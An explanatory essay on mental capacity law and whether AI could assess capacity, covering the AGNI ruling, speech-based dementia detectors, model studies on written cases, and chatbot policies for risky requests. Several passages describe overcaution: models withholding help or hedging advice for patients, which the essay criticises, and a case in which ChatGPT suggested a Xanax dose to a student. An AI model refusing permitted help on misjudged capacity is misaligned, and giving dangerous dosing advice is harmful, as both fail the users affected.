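This protects people from officials who underestimate them, but it leaves Kieran more exposed to friends like Lee. Peru has not completely abandoned the older approaches. Its Civil Code still restricts the capacity of habitual drunkards and of people who squander their property, and the second rule is close to an outcome approach. Ireland has declined to go as far as Peru. The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Ireland told the committee it would keep substitute decision-making where "necessary".

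### Consent from someone who lacks capacity

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave legal effect to some people's preferences in a different way. The case, *AGNI*, was about when care becomes a deprivation of liberty, which the European Convention permits only with legal safeguards.

The court's 2014 decision in *Cheshire West* had set an "acid test". A person who lacked capacity to decide about their care was deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they were happy. The case was usually read to mean that a person without capacity could not validly consent to these arrangements. English authorities therefore had to deal with large numbers of people in care homes and hospitals. Stavert and McKay cite an estimated 332,455 applications for authorisation in 2023–24, compared with 52,458 new detentions under the Mental Health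 Act.

*The AGNI Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (2026), from 39 Essex Chambers, explains that Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise the official code so that people could consent by showing, in words or conduct, that they were content with their care. The Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether this would breach the European Convention on Human Rights. The seven justices unanimously held that it would not, and overruled *Cheshire West*.

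According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the acid test had departed from the European court's case law. Judges must now look at the whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how normal the setting is and whether the person objects. Consent for this purpose is different from legal capacity and requires only that the person has a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can communicate whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent.

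Suppose that Mrs Hale lacks capacity to decide where to live, and staff at her care home keep the front door locked. If she knows that she lives there, says she likes it and shows no wish to leave, she may be giving valid consent to her confinement, and the state may not have to authorise it. She isn't giving valid consent if she tries the door every afternoon and asks for her coat. In both cases, others still decide where she lives, based on her best interests.

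This takes seriously the views of people who fail a functional test, and it could spare contented residents a procedure they neither want nor understand. But the safeguards are also meant to bring in an outsider. A resident may smile at staff because she depends on them or because a sedative has made her placid. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities involved in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Opponents had told the court that the idea of a "positive attitude" was "highly subjective and hopelessly vague", according to Weightmans, a law firm.

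Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reproduces passages in which the justices acknowledged the difficulty, noting that some people communicate only through sounds or gestures, and that carers can misuse sedatives and restraints even in a person's own home. The court left much of the detail to the revised code and further guidance, but the ruling took effect at once, so staff had to apply it before that guidance existed. 39 Essex Chambers points out that nobody can appeal against the ruling to the European court, because it did not decide any individual's rights.

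The outcomes of the new approach have already proved hard to predict. In October 2026 Mr Justice Humphreys applied it in Northern Ireland to a 13-year-old boy with autism and a learning disability, who lived under close supervision after many assaults on staff. The judge found that the boy's liberty was restricted but that he was not deprived of it, because he went to school and a youth club and seemed content. He warned that without a clear rule, different judges "can and will reach different decisions in very similar cases", as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reports.

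People who fall outside the safeguards still have a right to respect for their private life under Article 8 of the Convention. Judge Burrows has begun to work out what this requires, most recently in a case about twin sisters, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) covers. For a resident like Mrs Hale, the most useful protection would be regular visits from someone independent of the care home, who could see her away from staff and ask whether she still wants to stay.

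## Could software judge capacity from what a person says or writes?

Using software would be much cheaper than sending an independent visitor to every care home resident. A program could analyse how somebody talks to estimate whether their brain is impaired, or a chatbot could ask the same questions as a human assessor. Researchers have built many programs to detect impairment, but very few have studied chatbots as capacity assessors.

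### What the detectors measure

Much of this research is about Alzheimer's disease. Researchers typically show people the "Cookie Theft" picture, in which a boy steals biscuits behind a woman's back while her sink overflows, and record them describing it. People with early Alzheimer's take longer and leave out more of what is happening, according to *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*.

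A detector turns each recording into numbers. Some measure timing, such as the length of pauses and the speed of speech. Others measure vocabulary, such as how often the speaker repeats words, or coherence, such as how well the parts of the description connect. Newer systems also use a neural network, already trained on a huge amount of other speech or text, to convert the recording or transcript into a long list of numbers that people can't easily interpret. A statistical model then learns which numbers tend to go with a diagnosis.

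Someone typing to a chatbot leaves no audible pauses, and a spellchecker may correct their mistakes, so a detector has less evidence to use. Researchers have also tried to detect depression and suicidal thoughts from what people post online. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 92 studies and reports that much of the field relies on small or unbalanced datasets, and that few studies have tested the models in real healthcare settings.

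### The ADReSS challenges

*Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2020) introduced ADReSS, a competition in which research teams could test software for detecting Alzheimer's on the same recordings. The recordings came from 78 people with Alzheimer's and 78 without it, with the two groups matched for age and gender. Earlier studies had often used unmatched groups, so a detector could do well partly by recognising older voices. Some had also used several recordings of the same person, so a detector could recognise the speaker instead of the disease.

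Teams trained their detectors on 108 people and tested them on the other 48. The organisers' simple detectors classified 62.5% of the test group correctly from sound alone, and 75% from language measures based on human transcripts. Guessing would get about 50%. The language-based detector correctly identified 15 of the 24 patients and 21 of the 24 healthy people.

Later competitions were harder. *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (2021) describes one that provided no human transcripts. *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2023) describes another, in which teams had to train models on English descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture and then classify Greek speakers describing a different picture.

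Some newer systems have better reported results. *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis*, a review published in 2026, cites a voice test that detected 90% of people with cognitive impairment and correctly ruled it out in 82.9% of those without it. Another system predicted with 78.5% accuracy whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within six years.

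Results would probably be worse outside the laboratory. With only 48 people in a test, a detector that is 85% accurate could easily score between 75% and 95%. The ADReSS groups were also fairly easy to tell apart. In the test set, the patients averaged 19.5 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination and the healthy people averaged 28.8, while many people whose capacity is in doubt would score between the two. The recordings are also old, and *Beyond surface form* (2025) notes that they were made in Pittsburgh between 1983 and 1988.

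A detector may also learn to rely on irrelevant features of the recordings. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The researchers separated recordings into the patient's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silences. A detector that can pick out patients from the silences alone may be responding to the room or the microphone.

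*Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026) warns that a model trained on one collection of speech may learn patterns found only in that collection. It also argues that heavy reliance on English recordings limits how well detectors work for other languages, dialects, cultures and levels of education. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) is one attempt to fix this, with recordings of patients and healthy volunteers from nine German memory clinics. But a chatbot company would need evidence about all the people who use its product, including those who write late at night or in a third language.

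### Why a detector is not a capacity test

Even a perfect Alzheimer's detector would show only that a person belongs to a group, so using it to decide who may make a choice would be a status approach.

Mrs Hale might have answered the question about going home by accepting the risk of another fall, or by relying on her dead husband. These answers pointed to opposite conclusions about her capacity, but a detector that measures her pauses and vocabulary could give both the same score.

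A detector would misjudge other people for different reasons. It might flag a man who speaks in fragments after a stroke but understands everything. It might easily pass CT, who remained fluent after his brain injury, or a woman with psychosis who explains in perfect sentences that her tablets are poisoned.

Software can also give a memory test directly. *Machine Learning–Based Cognitive Assessment With The Autonomous Cognitive Examination* describes a 19-question test that people take on their own device. The test uses 79 algorithms to score their answers and uses the device's location to check whether they know where they are. This could save clinicians a lot of time, but the score has the same limits as one from a memory test given by a doctor.

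A developer could instead train a detector on people whose capacity experts had already assessed. But experts often disagree about difficult cases, so the detector would learn from uncertain answers. It would also need examples from many kinds of decision, because capacity is specific to each decision.

### One flag in ten

A risky request here means an adult's lawful request to an AI system for information or an action that mainly endangers the person asking. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company runs a detector for incapacity on 1,000,000 risky requests, 2% of which come from people who lack the capacity to make the decision. The detector flags 85% of the requests from people who lack capacity and clears 85% of the rest.

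| | Person lacks capacity | Person has capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17,000 | 147,000 | 164,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 833,000 | 836,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 17,000 of the 164,000 flags are correct, or about one in ten, because the detector has the same error rate for capable people and people who lack capacity, but there are 49 times as many capable people. Of the requests it clears, 99.6% come from capable people, a small improvement on the 98% among all requests.

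It is optimistic to assume 85%, because detectors built to recognise Alzheimer's may be worse at recognising incapacity. The voice test that detected 90% of impaired people and cleared 82.9% of the others would do no better, flagging 18,000 requests correctly and about 168,000 wrongly. A detector that caught 17,000 people without capacity would have to clear 98.3% of those with capacity for half its flags to be correct.

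Nobody knows what share of risky requests come from people who lack capacity, and the detector's usefulness depends on it. If the share were 10%, about 39% of the flags would be right. If it were 0.5%, fewer than 3% would be. On medical wards, where about 26% of patients lacked capacity in the meta-analysis by Sessums and colleagues, about two in three flags would be right, so the detector could help a hospital doctor even if it were almost useless to a chatbot company.

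The company could run a second check on the flagged requests. If this check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 40% of the remaining flags would be right. But two checks that both penalise short, hesitant sentences would wrongly flag many of the same people. The second check would also clear some people who lack capacity.

### Could a chatbot ask the questions itself?

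A chatbot could avoid the status approach by asking about the decision. Priya, a hypothetical user, tells a chatbot that she plans to consume only water for ten days and asks for a daily plan. The chatbot explains that she may faint, that the salts in her blood may fall low enough to disturb her heartbeat, and that eating normally too soon afterwards can be dangerous. Then it asks her what could go wrong.

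"I could faint, my salts could drop and mess up my heart, and I have to start eating again slowly," she writes.

Priya's answer is correct, but all of it was in the message just above, so she could have copied it from the screen. Human assessors also explain the facts and ask the patient to repeat them, as in the MacCAT-T, but the patient usually has to answer from memory.

The chatbot could test her understanding better with a question that its explanation did not answer. It might ask what she would do if she stood up on the fourth day, alone in her flat, and everything went dark. If she says she would sit down, end the fast and ring her sister, she has applied the information to her own life. If she says it won't happen because she drinks plenty of water, the chatbot should explain again and ask a different question.

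| Part of the Act's test | What the chat can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Whether the answers apply the facts to a new situation | Whether Priya wrote them |
| Retain | Whether she contradicts what she said earlier | Whether she remembers it or is reading it |
| Use or weigh | Whether her reasons take the danger into account | Whether she can act on them, and whether someone is pressing her |
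| Communicate | Whether she states a steady choice | Whether the choice is hers |
| Causal link | What she says about her health | Whether an impairment causes any inability |

Reading the facts from the screen doesn't count against Priya, because the support principle allows this kind of help. But a transcript looks the same whether the screen is helping her think or supplying words she doesn't understand.

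The chatbot also can't be sure who is typing or who else is in the room. If Kieran asked it to transfer £2,000 to Lee, Lee might be holding the phone. Joan's nephew could stand behind her while she explained, clearly and in her own words, that she wanted to move into a care home. A human assessor could ask him to leave the room, but if a chatbot asked whether Joan was alone, he could read the question too. Video or voice would help, although neither would reveal everyone in the house.

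Coaching is easier online than on a ward. If millions of people got similar questions, some would post the answers that worked, and others could paste the questions into a different chatbot. Anyone could also start a new conversation and try again. Suppose a person who lacks capacity has a 20% chance of giving acceptable answers each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Kieran's social worker also went back, as the support principle requires, but she considered both of his conversations together rather than just accepting the better one.

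A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has one advantage over an assessor who meets Priya once. If she has told it about three previous fasts in which she promised to stop if she fainted, then carried on when she did, it can ask what will be different this time. This might also reveal the gap between what someone like Tom promises and what he does. But the chatbot has only Tom's own account to go on, and he doesn't remember missing his insulin.

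Many users would refuse to answer at all. *Presumption of capacity*, by Karim and Hurst, discusses Mrs Justice Theis's later ruling in *MacPherson v Sunderland City Council*, from May 2025. The court reaffirmed that the presumption of capacity applies even to people who refuse assessments, and gave limited weight to expert evidence based solely on papers. A chat is better evidence than a file in one respect, because the chatbot can ask follow-up questions. But a user's refusal to answer gives it no reason to think that they lack capacity.

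### How models do on written cases

No published study seems to have had a language model interview people about a real decision and then compared its assessment of their capacity with experts' assessments. Several studies have given models written cases instead.

The closest study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026), covered 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had referred to a hospital between 2018 and 2024. A board of three specialists had examined each person and recommended one of several outcomes under the Turkish Civil Code. The researchers summarised each case without the board's conclusion, added the text of the law, and asked three language models to choose an outcome. The table shows how often each model agreed with the board. It leaves out the only case in which the board recommended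 guardianship for addiction or wasting money.

| The board's recommendation | Cases | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship because of mental illness or deficiency (Article 405) | 154 | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Guardianship at the person's own request because of age, disability or illness (Article 408) | 27 | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| A legal adviser for certain transactions (Article 429) | 18 | 17% | 78% | 17% |
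| No guardianship | 34 | 91% | 94% | 97% |

Overall, the models agreed with the board in 79.5% to 86.3% of cases, but a program that recommended full guardianship for everybody would still have agreed in 66%. The models were good at recognising people at the two extremes but bad at the cases in between, where the law offers something less drastic than full guardianship.

When the board chose Article 408, the models most often chose full guardianship. Aydogan and colleagues suggest that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and impairments, and too little to the abilities people still had. But the summaries left out whether the person had asked for a guardian, which Article 408 requires. A good assessor would have noticed the gap and asked. This experiment can't show whether the models would have asked, because the researchers told them to pick one outcome.

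The boards themselves may have relied heavily on diagnosis. They recommended full guardianship for 91% of people with dementia. A model could therefore agree with them most of the time by treating dementia as the answer, and the researchers would count this as accuracy. (The boards may also have been right, since people whom a court refers are likely to be more severely ill than most people with dementia.)

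The models also didn't do the hardest part of the work, which is questioning the person and interpreting the answers. In the example that the researchers published, specialists had already done both, and the summary given to the models says that a woman had difficulty understanding the interview and that her insight and judgement were impaired.

A month later, the models repeated 94% to 97% of their answers. This is much more consistent than many human assessors, but the repeated answers include mistakes. A widely used model could misjudge the same kind of person everywhere it is used, while a careless social worker affects only the people on her own list.

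In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave three older models 44 invented cases about patient autonomy, six of them about capacity to consent. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses to go to hospital. The models agreed with the majority of five physicians in 22 to 27 cases at first, and in 38 to 40 after the researchers rewrote the models' instructions. But the researchers kept revising the instructions until results on these same cases stopped improving, so the higher figures probably overstate how well the models would do on new ones.

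Models can also learn a profession's values along with its knowledge. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD and dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models. All of them rated how well each person in the cases functioned, then answered a question from Polish disability boards about whether the person needed constant or long-term care or assistance. The question concerns support rather than capacity, but it too requires an assessor to answer yes or no based on a description of someone.

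In both the human group and the models, ratings of how well people functioned were not significantly associated with decisions about support. The samples were small, so the study may have missed a weak association. The models and physicians granted support less often than the psychologists did. They interpreted a person's "basic life needs" mainly as survival and self-care, leaving out communication and social life. The phrase "use or weigh" is equally loose, and a model might interpret it using medical assumptions that nobody has discussed.

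The models also scored higher than the experts on self-reported intellectual humility, averaging 41 against 29. The models' scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were, so a chatbot response that includes "I may be wrong about this" does not necessarily reflect more careful judgment.

Newer models would probably do better on most of these written cases. No improvement in reasoning, however, would let a model see Joan's nephew.

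### Models as interviewers

The best evidence about asking questions comes from a study of psychiatric interviews. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model by letting it practise on simulated patients. They compared it with the untrained version in 120 text conversations in which psychiatrists played the patients. Other psychiatrists, who did not know which version had written what, preferred the trained one in 77% of the paired cases.

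Some of the simulated patients held back important facts until the interviewer had earned their trust or asked the right question, as real patients do. The trained model sent a median of 60 messages per conversation, compared with 8 for the untrained one. It still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated interviews. In another test, with 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe responses, it underestimated how urgently the person needed help in 12.9% of cases, down from 30.5% before training.

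Schmidgall and colleagues point out that such omissions are hard to filter out, because the model fails to ask something but writes nothing harmful. A capacity interview would have the same problem if the chatbot never found out that Priya had fainted during her last fast.

These figures show that practice can greatly improve a model's interviewing. They don't show how the model compares with a psychiatrist, or how a larger model would do. Diagnosing someone is a broader task than finding out whether they can make one decision, so a capacity interview might need fewer questions. But few people who ask a chatbot for a fasting plan would answer even 20 questions.

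### AI in professionals' reports

Professionals can use AI without having it judge anyone. A social worker might use it to transcribe a conversation, correct her grammar or shorten a report. These uses carry smaller risks, but a recent family case shows how easily a limited use can expand.

In *Cornwall County Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker wrote five assessments of parents and relatives for the court. She had explained that she made limited use of Microsoft Copilot and did not use it for her professional analysis. But according to The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026), later reports contained remarks that the software had apparently generated for her, including that the new version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". She seems not to have read the reports closely before submitting them.

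Judge Flexman saw no significant problem with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or improve spelling and grammar. He thought the rule requiring experts to disclose help from third parties could also apply to AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that such disclosure is in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure.

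The Cornwall case was about children, not mental capacity, but capacity lawyers may have noticed it too. Mental Capacity Law and Policy announced that the December 2026 report from 39 Essex Chambers includes a "salutary tale of the expert and AI", which may be this case, though the announcement doesn't name it. The lesson also applies to capacity reports, because they are useful only if the reasoning is the expert's own. If a judge can't tell whether a sentence about "use or weigh" came from the psychiatrist or from Copilot, the psychiatrist may be unable to defend it in court.

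Transcription may be riskier for capacity assessments than the judge's remarks suggest. The Transparency Project describes research by JUSTICE, a law reform charity, on a tool that council social workers use to record and transcribe their notes. The original audio is not kept, and the tool tends to fill in gaps. If Mrs Hale, whose husband died nine years ago, says, "My husband will get me up the stairs," and the tool records this as "Mrs Hale has family support at home," it has deleted the best evidence that she lacks capacity. It could also make the opposite mistake and record a joke about him as a delusion.

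AI advice may also affect what experts conclude. In a small part of the Turkish study, two forensic specialists reviewed 60 cases, first without a model's recommendation and later with it. They revised their initial view in 13.3% of the unaided reviews and 6.7% of the aided ones. The model may have helped them reach the right view initially, but they had also seen the cases before, and a fluent explanation may have discouraged them from reconsidering. Aydogan and colleagues warn that experts may trust a wrong answer because the explanation for it is convincing.

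An assessor can reduce these risks by writing down a provisional conclusion before reading the model's. She should also check the transcript on the same day, while she still remembers the conversation, and keep the person's exact words wherever the conclusion depends on them.

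## Should an AI test capacity before honouring a risky request?

People already ask chatbots how to fast, whether to stop their medicines and where to send their money. Chatbot companies have had to decide how to respond without knowing whether software can assess capacity. Three of the largest have published rules.

### The developers' rules

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's models, which run ChatGPT, should give people information about medical, legal and financial matters but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. The models should also try to prevent imminent physical harm without being judgmental. When someone asks for advice about an activity that could injure or kill them, the model should consider how dangerous the activity is and how much skill it takes to do safely.

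In one of OpenAI's examples, the model comes close to judging a user's capacity. The user hasn't slept for two nights, feels "closer to universal truths" and wants the cheapest flights to Iceland for the next day. In the approved reply, the model doesn't look for flights. It mentions the lack of sleep, suggests that the decision may be impulsive, and encourages the user to rest and talk to a professional or someone they trust. Most people can fly to Iceland safely, so the model is withholding help because of how this person seems. It also asks no questions, so it might give the same reply to an astronomer who is excited about their work and has been kept awake by a newborn baby.

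That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised it in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The revisions mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits, so the rules for adults who want to take risks have probably changed little.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives more weight to the user's right to choose. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should respect that "this is the person's decision to make". Anthropic considers it a fault for Claude to be condescending about people's ability to make informed decisions. But it also wants Claude to be more careful where its users are likely to include vulnerable people, and to avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them. Because many people send Claude similar messages, Anthropic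 suggests imagining 1,000 people sending a message and choosing the reply that would be best for the whole group. A capacity assessor, by contrast, has to assess one particular person.

Under Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, its chatbot should not produce instructions for self-harm, including eating disorders. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to generate content that facilitates self-harm. As worded, neither ban depends on the state of mind of the person asking.

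Published rules are weak evidence of what chatbots do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's rules as partly a target for future behaviour. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how models respond when people with and without capacity make the same risky request.

The nearest study is *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 41 models. It used 19 descriptions of people, most of whom had a mental health condition. Each description had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient, and the models produced 35,055 replies in total. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice.

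The models may have been responding to the person's role or to their writing, because the clinicians' versions used medical terms and the patients' versions had spelling mistakes. A chatbot that told people less because they couldn't spell would undermine the support principle. However, Flathers and colleagues asked the models to recommend treatments, not to help with anything dangerous, and did not define correct answers, so the audit can't show whether the models were too cautious.

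### Four policies and three requests

Priya still wants a daily plan for ten days on nothing but water. Graham, who has bipolar disorder and has been stable on lithium for six years, wants help to stop taking it without involving his doctor. Bev has given an AI agent access to her bank account, and she tells it to send her life savings of £38,000 to Stefan, whom she met online seven months ago and has never seen in person. (Graham and Bev are invented too.)

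A company could presume that all three have capacity, explain the risks and then help. This treats them as adults, and they may do something more dangerous if the chatbot turns them away. Doctors usually reduce lithium gradually, because stopping suddenly makes a relapse more likely. If a chatbot refuses to discuss it, Graham may stop taking it tonight. The policy works much less well for Bev, because once the agent has warned her and sent the money, she may never get it back.

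Another policy is to assess users only when there is reason to doubt their capacity. This is closest to English law, especially since *TDB*, and most users would never be assessed. Suppose Graham writes at 4 a.m. that he hasn't slept since Sunday and that lithium has been suppressing his talent for currency trading. A chatbot that ignored this out of respect for his autonomy would make the same mistake as the services that left Mr Pryce in the cold.

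But a chatbot that finds incapacity, unlike a human assessor, can't pass the decision to someone else. If it finds that Graham lacks capacity and refuses to help, he still has his tablets and still decides whether to take them, but with less information.

A company that worries about missing people could assess everyone who makes a high-stakes request. Even hospital staff miss most patients who lack capacity, so waiting for doubt to arise would leave many people unprotected. Routine questions are also less insulting, because everybody gets them. (The company would not have to set a higher standard for riskier choices, only check capacity more often.)

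Bev would probably pass a capacity test. She understands that the money will leave her account, that she may not get it back and that some people online are crooks, but she believes Stefan isn't one of them. Victims of fraud often have capacity but are acting on false information, so a capacity test may not stop their payments. Bev might even take passing as a sign that the transfer was safe.

The remaining policy is never to assess anyone, and to set limits by type of request. An agent might refuse to send most of anyone's savings to a new payee, whatever the customer said about the payee. Nobody would have to prove their capacity to an AI, and the company could publish the limits so that people could debate them. This resembles an outcome approach, since the limits depend on how dangerous the choice is. But a person who fails under an outcome approach loses the right to decide, whereas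 Bev can still make the payment through her bank. The drawback is that the limits also block people who understand what they are doing, such as a woman who wants her agent to pay the deposit on a house.

| Policy | Priya's fast | Graham's lithium | Bev's savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume capacity and inform | Explains the dangers and writes the plan | Explains the risks and how doctors reduce the dose | Warns her about fraud, then sends the money |
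| Assess when in doubt | Writes the plan unless her messages raise a doubt | Asks questions if he seems manic | Asks questions if her account of Stefan makes no sense |
| Assess when stakes are high | Asks questions first | Asks questions first | Asks questions first |
| Set limits by type of request | Gives safety information, perhaps without a plan | Gives safety information but no personal dose schedule | Declines, and she can pay through her bank |

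### Telling and doing

A company can have one policy for chatbots that give information and another for agents that act. When a chatbot gives information, the user still has to act on it and can change her mind, as Priya can by stopping on the second day. If an agent sends Bev's money, she has no later chance to stop.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes causing harm from making it easier for someone else to cause it. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a class that a burglar happens to attend. OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025, under which an agent should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. These are good reasons to presume capacity when adults want information, and to set fixed limits on what agents will do.

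The boundary is not always clear. A schedule of how much lithium to take each week is technically information, but Graham would follow it like a prescription, without the blood tests a doctor would use to check that he was safe. A chatbot can explain why doctors reduce lithium slowly without setting his doses. It can also tell him that he may refuse lithium if he has capacity and is not detained under mental health law, so he doesn't need to hide the decision from his doctor.

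Priya's plan is closer to ordinary information. There are no meals to plan, so a responsible version would be mostly warnings, reasons not to start and signs that she must stop. A chatbot that gave her the warnings but refused to call them a plan would protect her very little.

The wording of a request can also change what kind of request it is. In another example from OpenAI, a user who hates being fat asks how to starve without others noticing, and the approved reply offers sympathy and alternatives. If Priya asked how to hide her fast from her family, a chatbot could decline to help with the hiding because of what she had asked for, without having to decide whether she had capacity.

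Even if a chatbot presumes that a user has capacity, it should not ignore signs of illness. One odd message from Graham justifies a question about how he is sleeping. If he has written every night for a week and slept less each night, the chatbot should tell him it has noticed this, say it may be a sign of mania, and urge him to contact his doctor or someone he trusts that day. A pattern is better evidence than a single message, but the chatbot must remember earlier conversations to detect one, which means keeping a record of his health.

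### Does the right to be unwise apply at all?

A developer could object that none of this concerns Priya's rights, because she is as free to fast after a chatbot refuses to help her as she was before. The unwise-decision rule protects people from interference but gives them no general right to assistance, as *Burke* showed for medical treatment. A private company that declines to write a fasting plan is probably not making a decision under the Act.

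This is mostly right, so companies may set limits. But the reason for a refusal matters. A pub may stop serving spirits to everyone at midnight. If the staff refuse a man at nine because his cerebral palsy makes him sound drunk, he can still drink elsewhere, but they have treated him as incapable when he isn't. A chatbot company does the same to a user if it withholds help because a model has wrongly classified him as lacking capacity.

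Refusing to give people information can also make them less able to decide. Graham can't weigh a risk of relapse that nobody has explained to him. A company that wants users to make capable decisions should therefore be most reluctant to withhold safety information.

The claim that a refusal leaves people free also weakens as they come to depend on AI agents. Suppose Bev is blind and uses her agent for all her banking because her bank's website works badly with her screen reader. If the agent refuses a request, she can't easily carry it out herself. The company should at least tell her what the agent won't do and help her reach a person at the bank. Anthropic requires something like the first by default, because Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

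### Who corrects a wrong finding?

In KK's case, a judge overruled the professionals, but a chatbot user who fails a hidden test may see only a vague reply and never learn that there was anything to appeal.

OpenAI already uses human review for a narrower purpose. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional service in which an adult names someone for the company to alert. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation before any alert goes out, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

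Reviewing findings of incapacity would take far more people. The hypothetical detector in the previous section flagged 164,000 out of every million risky requests, mostly wrongly. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 27,000 hours. If a million risky requests arrived every week, the company would need roughly 700 full-time reviewers, and ten minutes is much less than most capacity assessments take. A company that couldn't afford this would have to leave the software's mistakes uncorrected.

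Capacity tests would probably burden disabled people most. A man who types in fragments after a stroke might need half an hour to answer questions that take Priya two minutes. Someone who mentions bipolar disorder might face questions that other users never see, and would soon learn not to mention it. The chatbot would then have less information about the people who most need accurate safety information. If Priya took lithium but didn't say so, the chatbot couldn't warn her that dehydration can raise the level of lithium in her blood.

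In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. It also forbids them to treat someone unfavourably because of something arising from a disability, unless this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing deaths is clearly a legitimate aim, but a test that wrongly turned away many disabled people would be hard to call proportionate, especially if a fixed limit or a clear warning would have worked as well. A company has a defence if it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, about the disability, but that would be difficult to argue if it had used software to look for signs of one.

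### Secret conclusions about health

UK data protection law gives extra protection to health information, which can include a company's own conclusions about someone's health. A label such as "possible mania" on Graham's account could therefore count as health data even if he has never mentioned a diagnosis. The company may use such data only if it has a specific legal ground.

The obvious legal ground for using health data is explicit consent, but this rules out a secret test, and a user who lacks capacity may not be able to give valid consent anyway. Another ground covers protecting someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so the company would need the result of its test to justify running it. The Data Protection Act 2018 also lets organisations use health data without consent to safeguard certain adults at risk, including some at economic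 risk, but only where this is necessary and there are good reasons for not having consent. These grounds might cover an urgent response to one person in danger, but they look much less suitable for screening every customer.

A chatbot is much less intrusive if it replies to what Graham has just written about his sleep and keeps no label afterwards. He can see what prompted the reply and correct it ("I'm on night shifts"). If the chatbot keeps a hidden label, he may not know there is anything to correct, and the label could affect how the chatbot treats him months later, when he asks about a mortgage.

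### Pharmacists and banks

Other businesses do not test people's capacity before serving those who take risks. American courts have gradually required pharmacists to do more than dispense what the doctor prescribed. In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a patient took dozens of migraine suppositories because her prescription did not state a maximum dose. The Pennsylvania court held that the pharmacist should have checked with the doctor or made sure the patient understood, and the jury put 65% of the blame on the pharmacy.

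Later cases show that this duty can depend on what the pharmacist already knows. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacist overrode a computer alert about a customer's recorded allergy. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a narrow duty to warn her or telephone her doctor. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist should stop refilling prescriptions for dangerous drugs if a customer is using them unreasonably fast. Neither court required the pharmacist to find out whether the customer could understand, retain, use or weigh the relevant information.

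A chatbot could take the same approach. If Priya mentions she has diabetes, it must tell her that this makes fasting much more dangerous. If she says she fainted during three fasts and asks for a fourth plan, it has good reason to refuse and direct her to a doctor. Both responses depend on facts she supplied, and she can dispute them.

The duty also requires complete answers. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), Massachusetts' highest court upheld a verdict against a pharmacy that had given a customer a shortened list of side effects that omitted a serious one. A partial warning can make people feel safer than they are. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died in May 2025 with kratom, Xanax and alcohol in his body. ChatGPT had told him that combining kratom and Xanax was dangerous, but then suggested a dose of Xanax. His parents sued OpenAI in 2026. A capacity test might not have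 helped him, because he could have understood everything in that reply and still not known that no dose was safe.

The comparison has limits. A pharmacist usually has a prescription from a doctor who has seen the patient, and can ring that doctor. Graham wants to avoid his doctor, so a chatbot has no doctor to consult. The decisions also come from courts in individual American states, and other courts may not extend them to software.

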